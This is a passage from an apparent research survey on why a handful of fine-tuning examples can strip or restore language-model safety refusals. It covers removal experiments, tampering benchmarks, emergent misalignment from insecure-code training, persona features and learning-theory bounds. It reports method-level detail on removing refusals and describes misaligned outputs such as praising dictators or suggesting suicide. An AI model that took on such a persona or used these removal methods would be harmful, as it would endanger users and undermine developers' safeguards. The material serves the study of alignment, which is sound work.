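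There is also evidence that a model's internal activity reflects harm even when its output doesn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the responses grew longer. This pattern was clear only when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. If this finding holds generally, the thin layer is the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and the recognition itself is deeper.

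### Refusal without reasoning

Safety tuning could also be thin in the sense that refusals don't draw on the model's ability to reason. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested this in several assistants by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They trained simple classifiers on each head's output to find which heads best separated correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions, then switched off the top 10% of heads in the first 11 layers.

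| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | After | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Reasoning got much worse, but refusals hardly changed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models reject harmful requests by recognizing surface patterns, without understanding why the requests are harmful.

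The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Most of the harmful requests were blatant, and even a model with a sound concept of harm may need little reasoning to recognize a blatant request. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly from the earliest layers, but the harmless ones came from a collection of factual questions, so the classifiers may have told them apart by topic and phrasing. The few-categories reading would also predict a quick, early judgment of harm.

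In a second experiment, which bears more directly on how shallow the refusals are, Hu and colleagues trained base models on 16,000 general and 4,000 safety-related examples, with or without written reasoning. They then tested the models on harmful requests disguised in 20 ways, such as with slang, persuasion and other languages. Adding the reasoning lowered the average harmful-response rate from 26.0% to 7.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 30.2% to 6.6% for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was already safer, the rate fell from 9.2% to 5.4%. Evidently, the safety behavior learned from plain refusals was too narrow, and adding reasoning partly corrected that. So the thinness of the safety layer depends on the content of the training data as well as the amount.

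### How newer models fare

The best-known results on removing safety behavior come from assistants released in 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested removal on four open models from 2024, using six fine-tuning methods and up to 390 harmful examples in 13 categories. They then gave the models 1,900 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful when at least two of three judges agreed. The table compares low-rank adapters, training all the weights (which they added for comparison), and the method with the highest average rate of harmful responses, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

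| Model | Before | Adapters | All weights | Response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.1% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3% | 79.6% |

Adapter training on 13 examples, one per category, greatly increased the rate at which every model except Gemma 2 answered harmful requests. The rates leveled off at around 65 examples, an early plateau similar to the one in 2023. Mistral's results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning removes safety behavior, because it answered more than half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning.

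Gemma 2 is the exception. Adapter training on all 390 examples barely affected it, and even training every weight left it refusing or answering safely about half the time. The same number of harmful examples therefore affects models very differently, and safety tuning is not equally thin in all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in the developers' safety data, which has not been published. Gemma 2's resistance also had limits, since the most effective method gave it the highest rate of unsafe answers of any model trained that way.

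In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five versions that other researchers had hardened to try to make their safeguards durable. They searched for the most damaging settings and kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst case exceeded 0.74 for every model. These scores measure what a determined person can achieve but don't show how few examples it takes.

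Hossain and colleagues found signs that finished assistants and their base models differ in how well they resist tampering, but the difference ran in opposite directions for the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. This also complicates the idea that safety tuning simply adds a protective layer, since such a layer should make an assistant more resistant than its base model.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that removing refusals from recent models, such as Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, was not uniformly harder than from their predecessors.

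### Deliberate removal and ordinary use

A behavior that is easy to remove deliberately may still hold up in ordinary use. Neural networks tend to lose earlier training when they learn something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety after fine-tuning as an instance of this problem and adapts existing remedies. To show that safety is unusually thin, researchers would need to compare it with other trained habits, such as answering politely or in a certain format, under equally direct attack. General ability is a poor comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that models' average score on four ability tests changed little under most methods, but the harmful examples in those experiments did not target ability.

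Fine-tuning for a practical task often does little lasting damage to safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models ended up about as safe as they began. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer, and only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became less safe on average. The final versions were generally the most accurate at their tasks, so a developer would probably use them. Some of the safety scores are unreliable because the judges made errors on incoherent answers, though these errors mostly overstated harm.

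In the few-tokens experiments, Qi, Panda and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, database queries or mathematics left the Gemma assistant's harmful-response rate below 3%. For Llama, much of the damage seems to have come from starting at the full learning rate. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the harmful-response rate after training on dialogue summaries was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. The gradual increase made no difference when they trained on harmful examples, and the harmful-response rate was 89.4%. Accidental loss and deliberate removal of safety behavior therefore have different remedies, and results on one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

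This reply is less reassuring for developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. It also doesn't address some of the evidence for shallowness, since supplying the opening of a response requires no training. But it does weaken the inference from "easily removed" to "never deeply learned". A few gradient steps may change a model's responses without erasing what it learned about refusing. Later experiments, in which a single example restored lost refusals, suggest that this can happen.

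## The case that small datasets select behavior the model already has

A base model can act as an assistant before anyone trains it to be one. In 2021, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new question, and the model continued in the same manner with no change to its weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this case to explain that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different speakers. The training text comes from many people, real and fictional, so a model that predicts it well must be able to write like a careful doctor, a sarcastic forum user or the villain of a novel. A prompt makes some kinds of speaker more probable than others. On the selection reading, a small fine-tuning set does the same, but the change stays in the weights.

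If the selection reading is true, the few-categories and thin-layer readings can be true as well. Suppose the characters differ mainly in a few broad traits, such as willingness to hurt people. Then a few examples can determine much of the model's behavior, as in the few-categories reading. If a small change to the weights is enough to move from one character to another, safety tuning will also look like a thin layer. According to Marks and colleagues, the weakness to supplied openings fits too, because once a response begins compliantly, the most probable speaker is one who complies. The selection reading adds a claim about where the new behavior comes from, and therefore about what else should change with it.

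### Updating the odds between characters

Suppose a model can act as only two characters, a careful one $C$ and a harmful one $H$. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, $n$ examples with requests $x_i$ and responses $y_i$ would change the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{data})}{P(C \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(C)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, H)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, C)}$$

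Each factor in the product is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the response is from $H$ than from $C$. Suppose the odds of $H$ to $C$ start at 1 to 1,000 and every training response is three times as probable from the harmful character. After five examples, the odds are 243 to 1,000. After ten, they are about 59 to 1, since $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. If the harmful character fulfils 90% of harmful requests and the careful one 1%, those ten examples raise the harmful-response rate from about 1% to about 89%. The rate rises on every topic because the examples changed the odds between characters rather than the answer to any particular request.

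Ten more examples would bring the odds to 3.5 million to 1 but raise the rate by less than two points, which would explain the early plateau in removal experiments. The clarity of the examples matters more than their number. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 3, it takes 73 examples rather than seven to pass even odds. If the ten additional examples instead favored the careful character by the same ratio of 3, they would return the odds to where they began. A response that both characters would give equally often doesn't change the odds, even if it looks bad on its own.

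The numbers are invented, and real fine-tuning only loosely resembles this calculation. For example, training makes several passes over the same data, which would amount to counting the same evidence several times. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad behavior produces broad bad behavior.

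The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, and also on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter coding model.

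As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests to say that it was for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model was learning to produce the same code in both cases, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. In the calculation above, the stated purpose brings the likelihood ratio close to one, because a helpful teacher would write that code too.

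However, 6,000 examples is not a small dataset by the standards of the removal experiments. The result supports the idea that training can select a character, but doesn't show that a handful of examples is enough.

### A feature for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on 6,000 incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance or one of several other subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. In mixed sets of 6,000 good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared only once bad answers made up about a quarter of the health data, or 1,500 examples. For code, the share was about three quarters.

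They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They picked 1,000 features according to how much their activity rose after training on bad answers, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. The feature with the strongest effect made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm, and different datasets raised different mixtures of features, so the model seems to have more than one bad character that fine-tuning can select.

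A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned, to a similar degree, when fine-tuned on incorrect answers. The loss of a thin layer of refusals can't explain this result, because this version had no such layer.

The researchers also reversed the effect by taking the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 gradient steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four would make 140.) The result with health advice suggests that the 6,000 bad examples had not taught the model thousands of separate bad habits, since a hundred or so pieces of good advice should not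 have removed that many.

The recovery was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The broad misalignment also faded sooner than the insecure coding, since the model re-aligned with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which harmless fine-tuning hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. A model that passes general tests after 120 good examples may therefore still misbehave on prompts like those in the data that misaligned it.

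### Whether the character was there beforehand

Other groups have found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight standard questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in the largest model, without any bad training data, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Weakening or strengthening the right features lowered the rate to about 1% in some of the misaligned models.

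The selection reading requires that the character exist before the bad training begins. Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. He had the model read the same responses twice, with the speaker described once as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking those differences throughout later fine-tuning on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Random changes of comparable size had no such effect.

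This is strong evidence that the training used something already in the model, but the block also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't separate the broad change from the narrow one that caused it. The Qwen model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the structure might come from that training rather than from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly addresses this second limitation. It reports that directions associated with character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding those early directions to the finished assistant still changes its behavior.

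*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides evidence from good behavior too. It added the desired values to the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after assistant training, so pretraining apparently taught the model a character that it did not act out by default until then.

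### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, and found the general solution much easier to reach. They measured ease by efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when the model is slightly disturbed. Ease in this sense describes which solution training tends to settle on, not how many examples each solution needs.

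Selection could explain the difference. If the model already represents a malicious or careless character, strengthening that one representation makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable. For the narrow solution, the model must learn the bad behavior and also confine it to programming.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No run fit the training data equally well while doing meaningfully less damage elsewhere. However, all of these runs used low-rank adapters, which can produce more misalignment than training all the weights. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, adapters made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while training all the weights on the same data made 0.3% misaligned. Among adapters of different sizes, the smallest produced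 a rate of 10.4% and the largest 1.3%.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter, unlike a larger one, lacks the capacity to learn writing insecure code as a separate skill, so training falls back on a character the model already has. A run of only five or ten gradient steps might limit training in a similar way and so favor selecting existing behavior, but they varied the capacity of the update, not the number of examples. More capacity also didn't always prevent misalignment. When they trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned.

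### What the accounts predict

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have developed the idea of selection into a general account, the persona selection model. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they propose asking what sort of character would give that response to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

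This account predicts side effects with no obvious connection to the training data. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. The account also predicts that explicitly asking for insecure code during training should prevent broad misalignment, because the model is then only following instructions when it writes such code. Experiments with this technique, called inoculation prompting, have supported this prediction on general tests, but the work cited in *Knowingly Wrong* found that it too can leave misalignment in place on prompts resembling the training data.

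The narrower superficial safety alignment hypothesis holds that safety tuning teaches a model to choose between two things it can already do, fulfilling a request or refusing it, and gives it some standard ways to refuse. A few examples would then be enough, because the model has only one yes-or-no choice to learn. The hypothesis predicts that training can flip this choice without changing the rest of the model's behavior. It gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning on insecure code would lead a model to praise dictators, or that mentioning a security course in the training examples would prevent this.

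OpenAI's model without refusal training helps test the two accounts. Before any training on bad answers, it scored 7% for misalignment because of failures in a few narrow areas, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. This fits fairly well with the idea that the choice to fulfill or refuse a request is separate from persona. A defender of persona selection can answer that someone who helps with everything is obliging rather than malicious. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily persona selection can be made to fit a result after the fact.

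The other two readings lead to different expectations. If a model only sorts requests by a few categories of harm, bad training might change how it sorts them, but emergently misaligned models also give malicious answers to harmless messages such as "I feel bored." The thin-layer reading suggests that fine-tuning lets a model drift back toward its base version. Drake and Eberstadt measured that drift in four versions of the Qwen assistant, trained on secure or insecure code with adapters or with all weights. All four moved back toward the base model to a similar degree, but only the version trained on insecure code with adapters moved toward the misaligned character and became noticeably misaligned. Drift toward the base model was therefore not enough to cause malice in these models, though the experiment didn't test whether it weakens refusals.

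### Objections to the selection reading

The word "character" may only redescribe the data, since one can say of any model that turns malicious that training selected a malicious character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest that personas could be correlated with the behavior rather than be the mechanism behind it, and that a shift toward a toxic persona may just mean that the model now gives higher probability to bad text from pretraining. The experiments that add or remove internal features partly answer this objection, because they change behavior in the predicted direction.

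Predictions based on the content of training data have been less successful. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misaligned features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers derived from them did. This could be because an answer in the assistant's turn is evidence about the assistant and a story about a villain isn't. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted to a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. This is harder to explain, because it's unclear what bad character the upvoted answers would select.

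The effects are also often small. Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code produced misalignment rates of about 2% or less in Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, code for a security course led to misaligned answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as plain insecure code did (1.8% to 5.2%), so the original control result did not replicate there. If thousands of examples all pointed to one character, the calculation above would predict a nearly complete switch. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples comes much closer to a complete switch, producing harmful-response rates of 80% or more. The selection reading may therefore describe the loss of refusals better than it describes emergent misalignment, which is the best-known evidence for that reading.

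Fine-tuning may damage the characters rather than choose among them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), four families of models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Each character's repeated answers also became less consistent. Neither change seems to reflect a general loss of ability, since scores on a broad knowledge test did not detectably drop. But training on secure code had some of the same effects, raising GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%, so part of the damage comes from narrow fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente propose that selection and damage happen together.

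Some fine-tuning teaches new content. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles gain skill they did not have before. They also cite a comparison of models before and after assistant training in which fewer than 1% of internal features were new. That supports selection in general, but the new features in such comparisons often concern refusal, which safety tuning is meant to produce. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when continuing a plain document that begins as instructions for making a biological weapon. The document contains no conversation and no Assistant, so picking a character for the Assistant to play can't be the whole explanation. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but they also accept that assistant training teaches something new.

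## What the number of examples can and cannot prove

The few-categories, thin-layer and selection readings all explain why a few examples are enough to change how a model treats harmful requests, so we can't choose between them from the number of examples alone. That number does limit how much the examples could have determined about the model's behavior, and learning theory offers a way to calculate the limit.

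### How much choice a hundred examples settle

The bound given earlier for the few-categories reading also works in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the largest number of candidate rules, $|H|$, for which $m$ examples are guaranteed to be enough:

$$\ln |H| \leq \epsilon m - \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable share of errors on new cases, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding that share. A University of Wisconsin lecture traces the bound to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

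Karlin (2017) gives a short proof in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*. A rule that errs on at least a share $\epsilon$ of cases fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. With $|H|$ candidate rules, the chance that at least one such rule fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives the bound.

Suppose a learner has 100 examples, and we want at most 10% errors with 95% confidence. Then $\ln |H|$ can be at most $100 \times 0.1 - \ln 20$, or about 7.0, which allows about 1,100 candidates. Ten independent yes-or-no choices produce roughly that many, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

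This number measures how much choice among rules remained when fine-tuning began, not how complex the rules are. Each of the 1,100 candidates could be a single principle or a list of a thousand special cases, learned entirely in pretraining.

The number of candidates the bound allows also grows tenfold with every 23 additional examples. With 1,000 examples, as in LIMA, it allows about $10^{42}$ candidates, or around 140 independent yes-or-no choices. A model could therefore learn separately how to treat each of 140 kinds of request from 1,000 examples, so success at that scale is weak evidence that the model relies on a few abstract categories.

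Ten examples are too few for the bound to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, even with only one candidate, yet Qi and colleagues changed two assistants with ten. The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but many learners need fewer. If the only candidates were "refuse every harmful request" and "fulfil every harmful request", one example would be enough to tell which was right. Training can also favor some candidates so strongly that a long list needs no more examples than a short one. So we can't infer from a small number of examples that the list was short.

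The calculation assumes that one of the candidates is perfect. Without that assumption, the University of Illinois' *PAC Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a more demanding bound:

$$m \geq \frac{\ln |H| + \ln (2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,100 candidate rules, the learner now needs about 535 examples instead of 100. With that many, a rule's error rate on new cases will be within 10 percentage points of its error rate on the training examples. This is probably closer to safety tuning, where people disagree about borderline requests and no rule satisfies everyone.

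The guarantee covers only test cases from the same mix as the training cases. If a training set covers only fraud and malware, "refuse all harmful requests" and "refuse fraud and malware" fit it equally well, and the guarantee holds for both, but only the first rule refuses requests about weapons. Even within the mix, a rule that fails on every request in a category making up 5% of cases can still meet the 10% target.

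### Two models that respond alike to ten examples

An invented case shows how little the count reveals about a model's concepts. Suppose two models decide whether to refuse a request $x$ in the same way:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) + b)}}$$

The score $s(x)$ is 8 if the model recognizes the request as harmful and 0 if not. The term $b$ is a general tendency to refuse, which starts at −4. Both models refuse about 98% of the harmful requests they recognize and 2% of harmless ones.

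The first model computes $s(x)$ from a single concept of harm. The second has 1,000 separate rules, such as one for phishing and one for forged documents, and its score is 8 whenever any rule applies. Now suppose that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples lowers $b$ to −12 without changing the concept or the rules. Both models then refuse only 2% of harmful requests, including requests of the 990 or more kinds that had no example. Fine-tuning on ten refusals that raises $b$ back to −4 would restore both models, again without changing the concept or the rules.

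Training could plausibly change $b$ in this way, since all ten examples push it in the same direction, while each of the 1,000 rules is pushed only by examples of its own kind. Researchers have stripped refusals with a single prompt and restored them with a single example, and either of the resulting models could work this way.

Leaving a harm category out of the fine-tuning data doesn't distinguish the two models, because the second may already have a rule for that category. This test shows whether the categories share a decision, but not whether they share a concept. Researchers would need a kind of harm that is new to both models. The first would recognize it as harmful and refuse 98% of the time, while the second would have no rule for it and refuse only 2% of the time. Such requests are hard to find because nobody has a full list of what a model learned in pretraining.

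Researchers could also count the examples needed to change one kind of refusal without changing the others. They would learn more about a model from this count than from the number of examples needed to flip every refusal at once. Changing one kind should be easy in the second model, where each kind has its own rule, and harder in the first, which would have to learn an exception to its concept. Setting all 1,000 rules independently would take about 7,000 examples by the first bound.

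Similarly, a small number of examples doesn't prove that safety behavior is a thin layer. In both models, only a single number changed, but that number depends on a score that may require extensive computation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety and evaluation, makes a related point about studies that trace refusal to small components of particular models. Such findings support the idea that some refusal behavior is modular, but they don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

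All three readings are true of the first model, which has one concept of harm, a thin connection between that concept and refusing, and two existing behaviors to select from. Only the few-categories reading is false of the second model. We would expect a few examples to be enough in both cases.

### Measuring what is missing in bits

The number of examples is a crude measure of information, since one example may be a single word and another a long essay. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure are a finer one. In symbols, the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\tau$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

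$$C(T_\tau \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \tau\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The same quantity without the model is $C(T_\tau)$, and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks would require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short", so they plot the best score they can reach at each length.

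Programs that stored a prompt gave modest gains at the shortest lengths. Programs that stored training examples did best at medium lengths, and those that stored adapter weights did best at the longest. On grade-school mathematics, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and at least 2,800 of those bits are the Python script that runs the model. With about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), the score reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on it.

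Pretrained and post-trained models differ mainly in how long the program has to be. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% on the same mathematics test. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The pretrained version of the smaller SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself.

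Pretraining therefore makes a good score possible, and post-training makes it easier to reach. But post-training may have helped partly simply because the developers included training data for the mathematics test when they post-trained both models.

Even a program that fits in a small file can require millions of examples under the sample bound. Karlin gives a version of the bound for rules that can be written in fewer than $k$ bits, which replaces $\ln |H|$ with $k \ln 2$. With 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes), it would take about 8.3 million yes-or-no examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples partly because each target response contains many tokens that can each carry information. If each of LIMA's roughly 750,000 training tokens carried one bit, a rate invented for illustration, together they would carry 94 kilobytes.

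None of these figures is an estimate for safety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier a published model makes an unsafe task, but have not done so. Even a good estimate for refusal would have the same limitation as a count of examples, because the program that lowers $b$ is equally short for both of the invented models above.

### Style levels off before reasoning

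Different parts of a behavior can also need different amounts of data. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. They used GPT-4o to sort a Llama model's wrong answers in mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Mistakes in style and format leveled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the datasets grew to several thousand.

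Overall accuracy roughly followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/c}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $c$ depends on the model and task. If $c$ were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Such a curve has no obvious point at which the number of examples becomes sufficient.

The same study trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the first model's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. It did favor the more accurate model on multi-step questions. A preference test can therefore make a small dataset seem sufficient when the model has mainly learned to sound like a good assistant.

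Learning to refuse harmful requests involves both format and reasoning. Opening with an apology is a matter of format, so gains there should level off early, as harmful-response rates did in the removal experiments. Noticing a harmful aim that the user never mentions is closer to reasoning, and may keep improving with more data long after the model has learned to refuse blatant requests. The results of STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, fit this, since the smallest model did much better when its examples included the reasoning as well as the answer.

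Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this evidence is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis if the hypothesis specifies a target score. A short program may be enough to reach a good score even if the best possible score takes far more information. The target matters a great deal in safety. A developer may need few examples to make a model refuse 90% of blatant requests, but that number is a poor guide to how many it takes to get borderline requests right.

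### Why counts are hard to compare

The number of distinct examples is a poor measure of how much training a model received, because a run can pass through the same data many times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on long written reasoning for a fixed number of gradient steps, making either one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. The model trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on three difficult tests of mathematics and science.

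Part of the gain from repetition came from the model learning to finish its answers. After a single pass, it completed only 24% of them before running out of space, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. The gains leveled off once the model had memorized the training text.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, the loss on unseen data was lowest at around two passes and then rose. The two studies measure different things, so this may not contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, whose models' test scores improved even as this loss rose. Additional passes can still hurt performance, though. In one experiment in *Post-Training Science*, Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on customer support data, and its instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

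Selecting examples from a larger pool adds information that the number of examples doesn't measure. Picking one example out of 256 adds at most 8 bits, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Eight bits are also enough to identify the right rule in the earlier case of eight distinctions, for which the bound called for 86 examples. A researcher who trains a model on each of the 256 examples and keeps the best result could, in principle, supply all the information the model was missing. STAR-1 keeps 1,000 examples out of 40,961, and that selection can add at most about 6,800 bits.

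The number of examples also doesn't show how much each one contains. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better still. Counting the synthetic problem as one example leaves out the work that went into designing it.

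The number of examples is least informative in reinforcement learning, where much of the information comes from grading the model's answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem. At each training step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to that problem, and a program checked them against the known solution. The model didn't overfit until about step 1,400, after some 1.4 million graded answers.

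The model also learned less from the one problem than the result suggests. Wang and colleagues chose it by training the model on a pool of 1,209 problems and ranking them, but nearly any problem they tried alone raised the score by 30 points or more. Some of the improvement came from fixing the format of the answers. Training that only encouraged more varied output, without grading any answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. The training therefore seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had.

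Grades carry much less information than written responses. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised fine-tuning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning provides about one bit per graded answer. For 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, that comes to at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Predictable grades provide less. If 99% of answers are correct, each grade provides about 0.08 bits on average.

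The size of the change to a model is a separate matter again. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Using reinforcement learning on 7,500 grade-school problems, they raised its score from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on this test, which would make the gain much smaller, but the average over six tests still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%.)

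A tiny update can change how often a model refuses without showing how many concepts it uses to recognize harm. Morris and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by training only 13 parameters, but this does not mean that arithmetic consists of 13 concepts. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

In safety training, another language model often grades the responses, and its verdicts can reflect an entire policy on harmful requests. An experiment that uses one request and such a grader may therefore involve far more safety information than the request contains. Any comparison with training on ten written refusals would have to count the information that comes from the grader.

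### Whether larger models need more examples

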